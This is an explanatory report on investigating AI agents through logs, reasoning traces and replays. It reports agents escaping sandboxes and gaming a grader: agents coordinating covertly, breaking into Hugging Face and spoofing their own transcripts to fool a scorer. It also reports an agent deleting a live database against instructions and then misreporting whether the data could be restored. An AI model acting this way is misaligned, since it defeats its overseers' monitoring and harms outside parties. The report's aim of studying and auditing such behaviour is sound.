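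Both limits apply to agents. An agent with write access to its own logs can alter them, and it may run on the same machine as the software that computes the hashes. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026), a paper on verifying agents' records, warns that an attacker who controls this software can produce false records that pass every signature check.

### An intact record can be incomplete

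*Agent Flight Recorder* protects the integrity of the events it records, but completeness is an explicit non-goal.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of signing can close this gap. Applied to the retailer, the argument goes as follows. The supplier claims that a supervisor approved every late refund. Imagine two possible histories:

- The agent paid two late refunds, both with approval, and logged both.
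- The agent paid the same two refunds and a third without approval, and logged only the first two.

The log, the hashes, the signatures and the numbers that the witness stored are identical in both histories, but the claim is true only in the first. Any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both, so it cannot show that the claim is true.

An auditor may be able to prove from a few entries that a supplier broke its rule requiring approval for late refunds. One late refund with no recorded approval is enough, if the approval records are known to be complete. Confirming that the supplier kept the rule would require evidence about every refund.

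Zhao also gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway lists four. The fourth email doesn't prove that the agent concealed anything, because the log may have lost an entry or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would record the verdict on that email as undecidable until the company finds out who sent it.

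Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider and made its harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never written. All 28 runs passed the chain's integrity check because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

They also found unplanned omissions. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness refused them, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the model's message nor the refusal. It dropped messages for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Each record looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they kept a second log outside the harness.

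Careful reading isn't a good substitute for that second log. The researchers altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked people and AI models to spot the altered copies. The best model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

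### Making the log harder to bypass

A mandatory gateway prevents some omissions. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls a log complete "by construction" if no designated action can take effect before the software has saved an entry for it. For refunds, only the gateway would have the login for the payment system, so an agent that opened the payment company's website in a browser could not get past the login page.

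The arrangement works only if the agent cannot bypass the recorder. Dai and colleagues enforced this in 84 of their runs by blocking every network connection except the one through their recorder, and no other connection succeeded. This would be harder for a company, because its agents need many tools and its staff need their own logins. Some actions, such as editing files on the agent's own machine, also need no login. Ganesan's design would record every signed request to an outside service, but it would still depend on the harness to report those edits.

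The supplier also runs the gateway and could replace it with a version that leaves certain refunds out of the record. Attested hardware is meant to prevent this. *AI Identity* (2026) describes trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that isolate a program from the rest of the machine. The hardware can issue a cryptographic proof of which program is running there, which is called remote attestation. The retailer could check the proof against the published version of the gateway to confirm that the supplier hadn't modified it.

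The proof applies only to the program inside the protected area. If another of the supplier's computers also has the payment login, it can issue refunds without using the gateway, even if the gateway is unmodified. To prevent this, the payment company would have to refuse every request that didn't come from the attested gateway. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves attested hardware to future work and warns that a stolen attestation key would defeat it.

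### Comparing the log with someone else's

The retailer can also compare the supplier's log with records that the supplier doesn't control, such as the payment company's list of refunds. A refund on that list but not in the log points to an omission, and a refund in the log but not on the list may never have happened. The retailer should match individual payment numbers rather than totals, because a missing refund and an invented one of the same amount would cancel out.

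Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on their coding agents. Their second log recorded all traffic between harness and model, as well as every program that ran and every file that changed. Software then compared this log with the harness's record in both directions. The comparison exposed all 28 of aider's false records. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of the 66 alterations the researchers had made. It also flagged 15 records they hadn't altered, but SWE-agent had dropped messages from those.

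The operator of the second log could falsify it too, so the researchers asked the model's provider for its own copies of the calls. All 708 matched exactly. A provider's copy could be especially useful in the sofa case, because each call contains everything the harness gave the model to read. If the employee changed the policy page in the log, the original would still be in the provider's copy, assuming the provider had kept one and would release it.

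A harness could also give the model false information. In 14 runs, the researchers set up a harness to replace a failed test result with a passing one before the model saw it, so the model's traffic and the harness's record contained the same false result. The second log also stored the result code from the test program itself, which revealed the substitution in all 11 runs in which a test failed. In the sofa example, a harness might change the delivery date before passing it to the model. The provider's copy would then match the supplier's log, and only the order database would have the real date.

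These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the method has known gaps. When the researchers asked an AI model to add fake passages that the comparison would miss, it succeeded 35 times by reusing a genuine sentence from the same record. A stricter rule caught all 50 attempts in the next round but also flagged two of 21 unaltered records from another agent.

Outside records cover some actions much better than others. Payments are the easiest to check, because the payment company has its own reasons to count them correctly. A cloud provider may log file deletions, and a mail gateway logs emails. But a payment company's list doesn't show who was using the `svc-support` account. And if the agent looked up a customer's address or wrote "exception granted" in the supplier's own database, there may be no record outside the supplier.

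## What have logs shown when agents went wrong?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face investigated from the outside and OpenAI from the inside. A small team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, also spent six days at OpenAI reading its records. The three accounts agree on most of what the agents did, but differ on how many agents there were and what they were trying to do.

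The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to use a particular flaw to break into a program, then submit a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, which are isolated computers that should have had no internet access. But the agents could fetch software packages from an internal server running Artifactory, and they found ways to reach the internet through it. They then took over a sandbox that somebody else was renting from the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack.

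### The view from Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the break-in. Staff then used other language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. In a few hours they had a timeline and a list of the stolen credentials, which would normally have taken days. They couldn't tell which model had driven the attack, and wrongly suggested that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

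A longer timeline followed on 27 July. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The actions came from logs on the Modal sandbox, which Hugging Face matched against logs from its own platform. It obtained only some of the sandbox logs, while it was trying to stop the attack. The victim's best evidence came from a machine that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face, and it was partly luck that anyone could copy it.

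Investigators had the logs but couldn't read all of them at first, because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the report by the technology company noze, says that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after they worked out the encryption key.

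Safeguards on the first models that Hugging Face tried to use for the analysis blocked requests containing real attack commands, because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent to an outside provider.

### The view from inside OpenAI

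OpenAI had much more evidence. Its technical report draws on security alerts, storage from the Artifactory servers, files that the agents had left on an outside account, and transcripts of the agents' runs, which included reasoning traces. The company also reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs in millions of earlier runs to find out when the behaviour began.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on two sets of records. The first is a copy of a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files, which the agents had improvised on Artifactory by creating folders and using the folder names as messages. The second is about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and unedited reasoning trace.

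These transcripts didn't include a time for each action. OpenAI said it lacked the computing power and time to reconstruct the timestamps, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. METR therefore had the reasoning but only approximate times, while Hugging Face had times to the minute but no reasoning.

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
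|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Some of the Modal sandbox's logs, and its own platform logs | Alerts, server storage, files from an outside account, transcripts | Message board and about 1,300 transcripts |
| Reasoning traces | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sequence | 9–13 July, to the minute | May to July, mostly by date | Mainly 7–13 July, with estimated times |
| Number of agents | "The agent" | Many agents, running two models | About 1,200 on the board, of which 700 joined the attack |
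| Coordination | Commands and results passing through public websites | Message boards in use since May | Who wrote to whom, and who gave out work |
| Motive | Stealing the test's solutions | Cheating by finding solutions | Mainly learning how the scorer worked |

The accounts agree most closely on the order of events. According to noze's summary, 7,677 of the actions Hugging Face recovered, about 44% of the total, took place on 11 July, the same day that traffic on the message board peaked. This agreement is meaningful because the two counts come from different machines. Some smaller details differ. Hugging Face reports that the agents gained control of several of its server clusters at 22:43 UTC, whereas OpenAI places what seems to be the same step shortly before midnight.

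Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one. Its first disclosure had mentioned a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, so the company knew the attack involved many machines. But much of the activity went through the Modal sandbox, and hundreds of agents sharing one base probably looked like a single busy agent. The accountant in the sofa case has the same problem with `svc-support`. METR could count agents because each had its own transcript and signed its messages with a name it had chosen.

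The messages also show how the agents worked together. An agent called PHASEONE10841 started the main board on 8 July after concluding that its task was impossible. The next morning it passed its notes to a newer agent, which METR calls PHASEONE[big], that had the same task and more computing budget left. PHASEONE[big] sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

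The agents carried out the break-in in stages, passing what they found to one another. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them. Early the next day it discovered how to upload a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal its own files. Another agent repeated this and shared the instructions, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon a third agent, JAN183411, ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. A log of any one of these agents would have made little sense without the messages.

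### Did the agents want the answers?

Hugging Face concluded that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to its test. The evidence supported this, since the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to belong to ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. In some cases it had used a setting that simulates a command without running it.

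According to METR, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. They didn't submit these answers because they had read the research paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

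The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. It's hard to see how an investigator at Hugging Face could have guessed that the agents were trying to get around a nonexistent check.

How good is the evidence for this motive? METR had a language model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several labels:

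- 97 wanted the scorer's code, information about it or access to it.
- 89 wanted a solution or records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted shared equipment or credentials.
- 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, and they say these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's transcript either to copy its solution or to see how the scorer had treated it.

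I give those percentages less weight than the agents' situation. An agent that already has the flag and has judged its task impossible would gain little from a stolen solution. I therefore find METR's reading more convincing, but Hugging Face's could also be right, since most of the agents seem to have been pursuing both goals. OpenAI also had the reasoning traces and still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

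One of OpenAI's most useful findings didn't require any reasoning traces. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This strongly suggests that impossible tasks led agents to use the board, and it gives OpenAI a problem to fix even without knowing what the agents were thinking.

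### Missing and false entries

The METR team tested how complete its records were. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this it estimates that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But many transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' computers sometimes reset and lost recent activity. The team thinks it had a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July.

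Some of what the transcripts contained was false. The agents looked for ways to alter their own records to hide their cheating from the imagined scorer. Eventually they broke out of their containers (the software meant to confine them) and replaced part of the system that carried out tool calls. An agent could then appear to run one command while running another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command to print "REAL" and then pause, but the transcript shows the output "SPOOFTEST" and no pause.

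METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases it found were small and obvious experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. But the search missed some cases the investigators already knew about, and a more careful forgery would have been harder to find. A hash chain over the transcripts wouldn't have helped, because the output was false before it was recorded.

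OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave to METR. Both could be true if the monitors use a separate log, but METR guesses that a scoring model would have read transcripts like the ones it received. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing, so it doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

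Other questions may never have an answer:

- At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process killed them but doesn't know which. So nobody knows what they would have done next.
- OpenAI moved to a fresh Artifactory server on 6 July, which erased the earlier message board. It says that it preserved the old server's storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the move.
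- OpenAI copied the later board on 20 July. By then agents had administrator access to the machines it ran on and could have edited it. METR thinks this unlikely, since it never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message.
- About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI has since locked away. The investigators couldn't question it or run it again on the same material.

The investigators were also less free than their counterparts in aviation. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from reasoning traces, so the report paraphrases many others. METR took no payment, says the removals it didn't explain were unimportant to its conclusions, and praises OpenAI for supplying more data each time METR asked.

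### The warnings that people did read

OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before the attack. Most of the warnings in its report reached a person at the time.

| Date (2026) | What the records showed | Who saw it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Agents were still exchanging messages a month later |
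| 27 June | Network scanning by ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board | Incident responders | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | An outage, then signs that someone had taken over Artifactory as an administrator | Incident responders | OpenAI took the server offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual requests linked to Artifactory's accounts | Security staff | OpenAI stopped the tests, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

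OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It adds that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board. The responders on 27 June had correctly worked out what the agents were doing, but they had no rule or manager that treated agents secretly writing to each other as a reason to stop.

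Hugging Face had a milder version of the same problem. According to noze, several of its security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the company didn't connect the alerts or take them seriously enough in time.

Even with their logs, both companies found it surprisingly hard to see that they were investigating the same event. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed any of its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the agents had left on the outside account. They told Hugging Face, which had already cancelled two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The companies made the connection from a few identical strings in their logs, after four days of separate analysis had failed to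 reveal it. This is a good reason to record identifiers in full, or at least to hash them so that two companies can compare them.

Companies can also test new safeguards on old logs. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its coding product over some of the transcripts, and says it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Those results are preliminary, and OpenAI sells the product. The reviewer might also flag many harmless actions, and staff would then have to decide which warnings to take seriously, as they did in June.

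### Replit, Anthropic and a Medicare portal

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent not to make any more changes, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. When he asked why, the agent wrote that it had panicked. It also wrote that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to.

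Lemkin could read the chat and see the missing data the same day, so nobody had to wait months for a log. But the most readable account of the deletion came from the agent itself, which was a problem because a model asked about its earlier behaviour writes new text based on whatever is still in its context. "I panicked" is what a person might say after such a mistake, and it may have had nothing to do with the command. The agent's claim about restoring the data could at least be tested. An investigator can treat an agent's explanation like a witness statement and check whichever parts leave a trace elsewhere.

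Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches at the end of July and that they dated back to April. To date them to April, Anthropic must have had some record from that month. The dates alone don't show whether its staff read that record late, or read it early and took months to disclose the breaches.

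The Medicare case has a similar gap. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme, had been accessed in June. Even a perfect audit trail might have been no use to anyone in July, when OpenAI did not yet know of the access. A company that deletes its agents' logs after 30 days would have had none left from June by the time it learned of the access.

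According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to look for such incidents routinely, log every one, and investigate the worst in depth, ideally with outside researchers. The investigators would ask what motivated the agent and how its training led to that. METR says it has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Even if the retailer has a complete and accurate log of the sofa refund, someone still has to find the mistake in it. That's easy with three tool calls, but an agent that works for hours may take thousands of steps, and most of the odd-looking ones will be harmless. Fortune notes that most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack failed.

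In 2025, researchers began to measure how accurately the cause of a failure can be identified from agent logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected failures from 127 multi-agent systems into a dataset called Who&When. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the "decisive error", meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have led to success. The researchers then gave the logs to language models in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, or by having the model repeatedly choose which half contained the error.

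The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for identifying the responsible step was right only 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find each error in an agent's trace and also identify its type. It contains 148 traces from agents that answered research questions or repaired software, in which people had marked 841 errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models tested, scored about 11%.

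Both sets of scores are old, and newer models probably do much better. The tests were also hard. Who&When counts a step just before the marked one as wrong, though it might be close enough for a person to spot the error. The right answer also depends on a judgment about what would have happened if a step had gone differently. In the sofa case, the error could be the policy search returning last year's page, or the model paying without noticing the date on it. Either a correct page or a more careful model would probably have prevented the refund. The retailer can't resolve this from the log unless it also reruns the agent with each version of the page.

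More recent evidence from METR suggests that the problem persists. Its transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Even a transcript of one million tokens is about 750,000 words, which a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to finish. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. The team had six days on site, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading and spent about $400,000 of computing credit.

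The results needed a lot of checking. One of the analysis agents left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

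GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack, so METR was relying on a participant to read the evidence. METR found no sign that the model had lied but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

People misread complete records too. "PHASEONE" in the messages was the name of an agent, but for two of their three visits the investigators thought it referred to a stage of some large project.

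Low scores on these tests matter less to someone investigating a single refund than to someone with 1,300 transcripts, because checking a suspected cause is usually much easier than finding one. If the suspected cause is an outdated policy page, the accountant can open the saved page and check it in a minute, so several wrong suggestions from the model would waste little time. The suggestions are places to look and shouldn't go into a report as findings. Checking them this way requires a log that kept the page and gave each step a number, a time and a link to what the agent had read. An investigator with only a long block of text would have to accept the model's answer unchecked.

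## What cannot be learned if the reasoning was not recorded?

A log of an agent's actions can show that it broke a rule, but often not whether it made a mistake, followed bad information or ignored the rule. The log of the sofa refund has three actions: an order lookup, a policy search and a payment of $1,800. At least four explanations fit all three:

- The agent misread the policy and treated 45 days as within a 30-day limit.
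- The agent obeyed an instruction planted in the customer's message, such as a fake approval.
- The agent reasoned correctly from false information, such as last year's policy page or a wrong account balance.
- The agent knew that policy forbade the refund and paid it anyway to close the case.

An agent could have a reason to break the rule knowingly. Its supplier may have trained or instructed it to resolve as many complaints as possible without involving staff, and a refund ends a complaint faster than a refusal. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face looked for ways to hide their cheating from a scorer, so models do sometimes knowingly break rules.

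The table shows how far each additional kind of evidence would help. Replay means running the model again on the recorded context.

| Explanation | Full context | Reasoning trace | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the policy | Nothing looks wrong | Probably contains the mistake | Refunds stop when the context says outright that the request is late |
| Obeyed a planted instruction | The instruction is visible, but may have had no effect | May mention the approval | Refunds become rarer without the instruction |
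| Used false information | Usually settles the matter | Probably repeats the false information | Refunds stop when the information is correct |
| Knew the rule and broke it | Nothing looks wrong | May say so openly | Refunds continue even when the context says that the request is late |

Sometimes the context alone is enough. If the saved policy page allows 60 days, a careful clerk would also have paid, and the retailer can fix the search without knowing more about the model. A retailer that finds a fake approval would want to block such messages whether or not this one fooled the model.

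If the page was correct and nothing in the context looks suspicious, the accountant can't tell whether the agent misread the page or knowingly broke the rule. A date check in the refund tool would prevent both. However, an agent that knowingly breaks one rule to close cases will probably break others, perhaps by promising a delivery date it can't know or marking complaints as resolved when they aren't. The retailer would then have to change what the agent is rewarded for.

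Without the reasoning, the hardest explanation to establish is that the agent knowingly broke a rule, though its actions sometimes point to this. If the agent split the $1,800 into two $900 payments, each below a $1,000 alert threshold, or entered a false delivery date in the refund form, a simple misreading becomes much less likely. The sofa log contains no such actions. Similarly, the NTSB could establish what the relief first officer of EgyptAir flight 990 did with the controls, but not why.

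The retailer could also look at many refunds together. An agent that is bad with dates should sometimes refuse customers who qualify and sometimes pay customers who don't. If all 40 of its mistakes in a month closed the case quickly, the dates are probably not the whole problem. The pattern could still have an innocent cause, because customers complain about wrong refusals, which the agent then corrects, but nobody complains about a wrong refund. The pattern also can't prove what happened with the sofa, because it only describes the agent's habits.

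### Why the reasoning is usually missing

In many cases the supplier never receives the reasoning. *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, says that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the summary is off by default, so the harness receives an empty field and an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his coding agent's session logs to read its reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text.

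OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models and provides a summary only when the customer asks for one. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature for each reasoning step and a summary that may be empty.

Anthropic used to give customers more access to its models' reasoning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its reasoning in full, and a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation invited customers who needed the full text from Claude 4 models to contact sales. Developers can still read the reasoning of open-weight models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers that they can read all of the model's reasoning but shouldn't show it to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions.

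One reason to hide a model's reasoning is to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the first model's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives this as the reason for recent restrictions on reusing reasoning in an altered conversation. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety as the reason for showing only summaries of the reasoning.

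A summary is better than nothing, and Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a summary could easily leave out the evidence of a knowing breach, which might be half a sentence such as "this is past 30 days, but". Some Claude models also write progress updates to the user between tool calls. When a customer turns summaries on, these updates come back in the same format as the reasoning and the customer can't tell them apart, so an investigator could mistake a message to the user for the model's private reasoning.

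There may also have been no reasoning to record, since Claude can skip it on simple requests. The response then has no reasoning block, whereas hidden reasoning leaves a block with an empty text field. A supplier that saves only readable text can't tell these cases apart later, so it would do better to save the blocks as they arrive, including the encrypted copy of the reasoning. Anthropic's servers decrypt that copy whenever the harness sends it back during a conversation, so the company could in principle read a saved one for an investigation, if it still had the key and was willing to help.

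Even suppliers that can read the reasoning may have grounds to delete it. A trace about a refund might include a customer's address or the reason they gave for needing the money. It might also quote the supplier's standing instructions, which competitors would like to see.

### Should the supplier record it?

*Agent Flight Recorder* gives several grounds for excluding reasoning traces. Contracts may forbid customers to log them, the traces vary between providers and model versions, and they raise privacy and intellectual property concerns.

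The contractual reason is the strongest, because a supplier can't record what it has agreed not to record. The instability of traces is a weaker reason, because although it makes them hard to search or compare, an investigator can still read a trace in an unusual format, just as they would a witness statement with no set format. The privacy concern is real, but the recorder already protects sensitive tool calls by encrypting each event with its own key. The supplier could protect a trace the same way and open it only if someone disputed that refund.

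The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, calls for keeping reasoning traces. It cites Google's approach to secure agents, which captures intermediate reasoning only "where feasible". It also notes Google's warning that attackers can target the logs themselves, and a log with detailed reasoning would be a more valuable target.

The most ambitious proposal is in ASIS International's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box*, a short article by Steve Tidwell, a threat management director in the aerospace and defence industry. For every high-impact transaction, his "black box" would store:

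- the internal policy or "training cluster" that the agent cited as the main driver of its decision
- the top three alternatives that the agent discarded
- a probability that the decision would succeed
- a hash of every external file the agent had read in the previous ten minutes

The file hashes would be as useful as those in *Agent Flight Recorder*, but the ten-minute limit seems arbitrary, because an agent might act on a planted instruction it read an hour earlier.

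The other items depend on the agent's account of itself. A model has no list of the training examples that produced a given output, so any "training cluster" it cites would be a guess. Tidwell also proposes suspending an agent whose logic deviates by more than 15% from its historical baseline, but doesn't explain how to measure the deviation. He claims the record provides a "legal safe harbor" but names no law that grants one, and reports no tests.

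The second-highest FINOS tier offers a compromise in which the agent writes out its reasoning before each tool call, so the supplier has a readable text even if the provider hides the model's own reasoning. But Anthropic warns that several newer models may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in a response. A narrower instruction, such as "state the delivery date and the rule you are applying", would probably work. In the sofa case, "delivered 45 days ago, limit 60 days" would show that the agent was using a limit from the wrong page. An agent that knowingly broke the rule could write a false statement, but the accountant could check it against the context.

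The case for recording an agent's reasoning is strongest when the company's next step depends on why the agent acted. A retailer that can reverse a refund may be satisfied with the context and a date check. METR, by contrast, relied on the agents' reasoning to work out why they had attacked Hugging Face. Recorded reasoning may not be truthful, but that is a separate problem.

### Running the model again

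If nobody recorded the reasoning, the supplier can rerun the agent and see whether it issues the refund again. The harness has to supply the recorded tool results, because a live policy search might return a newer page and a live refund tool would send the customer another $1,800.

Repeating an agent's run exactly requires the same model, context and settings, and even then the output can differ. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the random seed, the state of the tools and how a provider routes requests between models among the sources of variation.

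Most of the randomness is deliberate. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "outside the limit" a 92% chance and "within the limit" 8%, about eight runs in a hundred will wrongly pick "within the limit", and everything after that may be different.

A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. But Anthropic's newer models reject any temperature other than the default, so an investigator can't turn off their randomness. Even at zero, small differences can remain because computers round numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A busy server may add numbers in a different order from a quiet one, and if two tokens are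 almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the software picks.

A single replay therefore proves little. Many replays with one input changed can provide good evidence. Suppose the customer's message contained a fake approval, and the supplier runs the agent 50 times with it and 50 times without it. These numbers are invented:

```
with the fake approval:       40 of 50 runs pay the refund   (80%)
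without the fake approval:     3 of 50 runs pay the refund    (6%)

share of refunds that depended on it: (80 - 6) / 80 = 0.925
```

If those rates are accurate, at least 92% of the refunds the agent pays with the fake approval would not have happened without it. That is strong evidence about the sofa refund, but it is still only a probability, and 50 runs give only a rough estimate of each rate.

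The same method can help show whether the agent misread the dates or knowingly broke the rule. The supplier could add "Delivered 45 days ago, 15 days past the refund limit" to the order record. If the refunds stop, the agent probably got the dates wrong. If they continue, the supplier could remove the instruction to resolve complaints quickly and try again. If refunds then fell sharply, that would suggest the agent was putting closing cases ahead of following the rule. These tests would show what the model tends to do in this situation, which is weaker than evidence of what it did on the day.

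Replay works badly for rare mistakes. If the agent misreads a date once in a thousand cases, the supplier would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. An agent that handles 20,000 refunds a year would make about 20 such mistakes, and those are the refunds that an accountant ends up reviewing.

Providers' safeguards against distillation also hinder investigations. On the Claude models covered by Anthropic's new restrictions, if an investigator edits the instructions or an earlier message, every reasoning block after the edit fails a check, and the request can return an error. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops a model's earlier reasoning if someone has rewritten a tool result that came before it. The supplier can still change the policy page and let the model reason afresh from there. But it can't change only the page and keep the original reasoning, which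 would help to show whether the model relied on the page or the reasoning.

An outside auditor is even more restricted, because OpenAI removes reasoning that another organisation tries to reuse, and reasoning blocks from some Claude models work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. An auditor working for the retailer would have to use the supplier's account to rerun the last step of the refund with the original reasoning.

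The provider may also have changed the model since the refund, which would undermine all 50 replays. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an agent's behaviour and the exact model, settings and retrieved data that produced it.

### Asking the agent why

The accountant could also ask the agent why it paid, but the agent would generate a new explanation rather than recall its reasons, as the Replit agent did when it claimed it had "panicked". In a fresh conversation with only the log, the model would be guessing, just as the accountant is.

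A model can also be wrong about a process it has just carried out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the method schools teach. This was a single sum by a small and now old model. But comparing 45 days with 30 is also arithmetic, and an agent that got it wrong might describe a sensible method that it had not used.

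Older OpenAI models such as o3 discarded their reasoning after each turn, so they had no access to it when answering later questions. GPT-5.6 models and recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the context by default. If the supplier saved the conversation with its encrypted blocks, the model could answer with access to the original reasoning, even though the accountant can't read it. The answer might then be better than a guess, but it might also be incomplete or wrong, and the accountant couldn't check it against the original reasoning.

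Asking the agent several times, in neutral words, would still be worthwhile. If the agent blames the policy page in one answer and the customer's message in the next, at least one answer is incomplete or wrong. Consistent answers are only weak evidence that the explanation is true, since the model may produce the same plausible story every time.

### What disappears first, and who can still reach it

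Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with a machine's memory and ending with its archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems. Here it is for the sofa refund, from the evidence that disappears fastest to the evidence that lasts longest:

1. The model's internal calculations in the memory of the AI developer's processors, which the next request may overwrite
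2. The full context that the model received, which disappears with the request unless someone saves it
3. Tool calls and results in transit over the network
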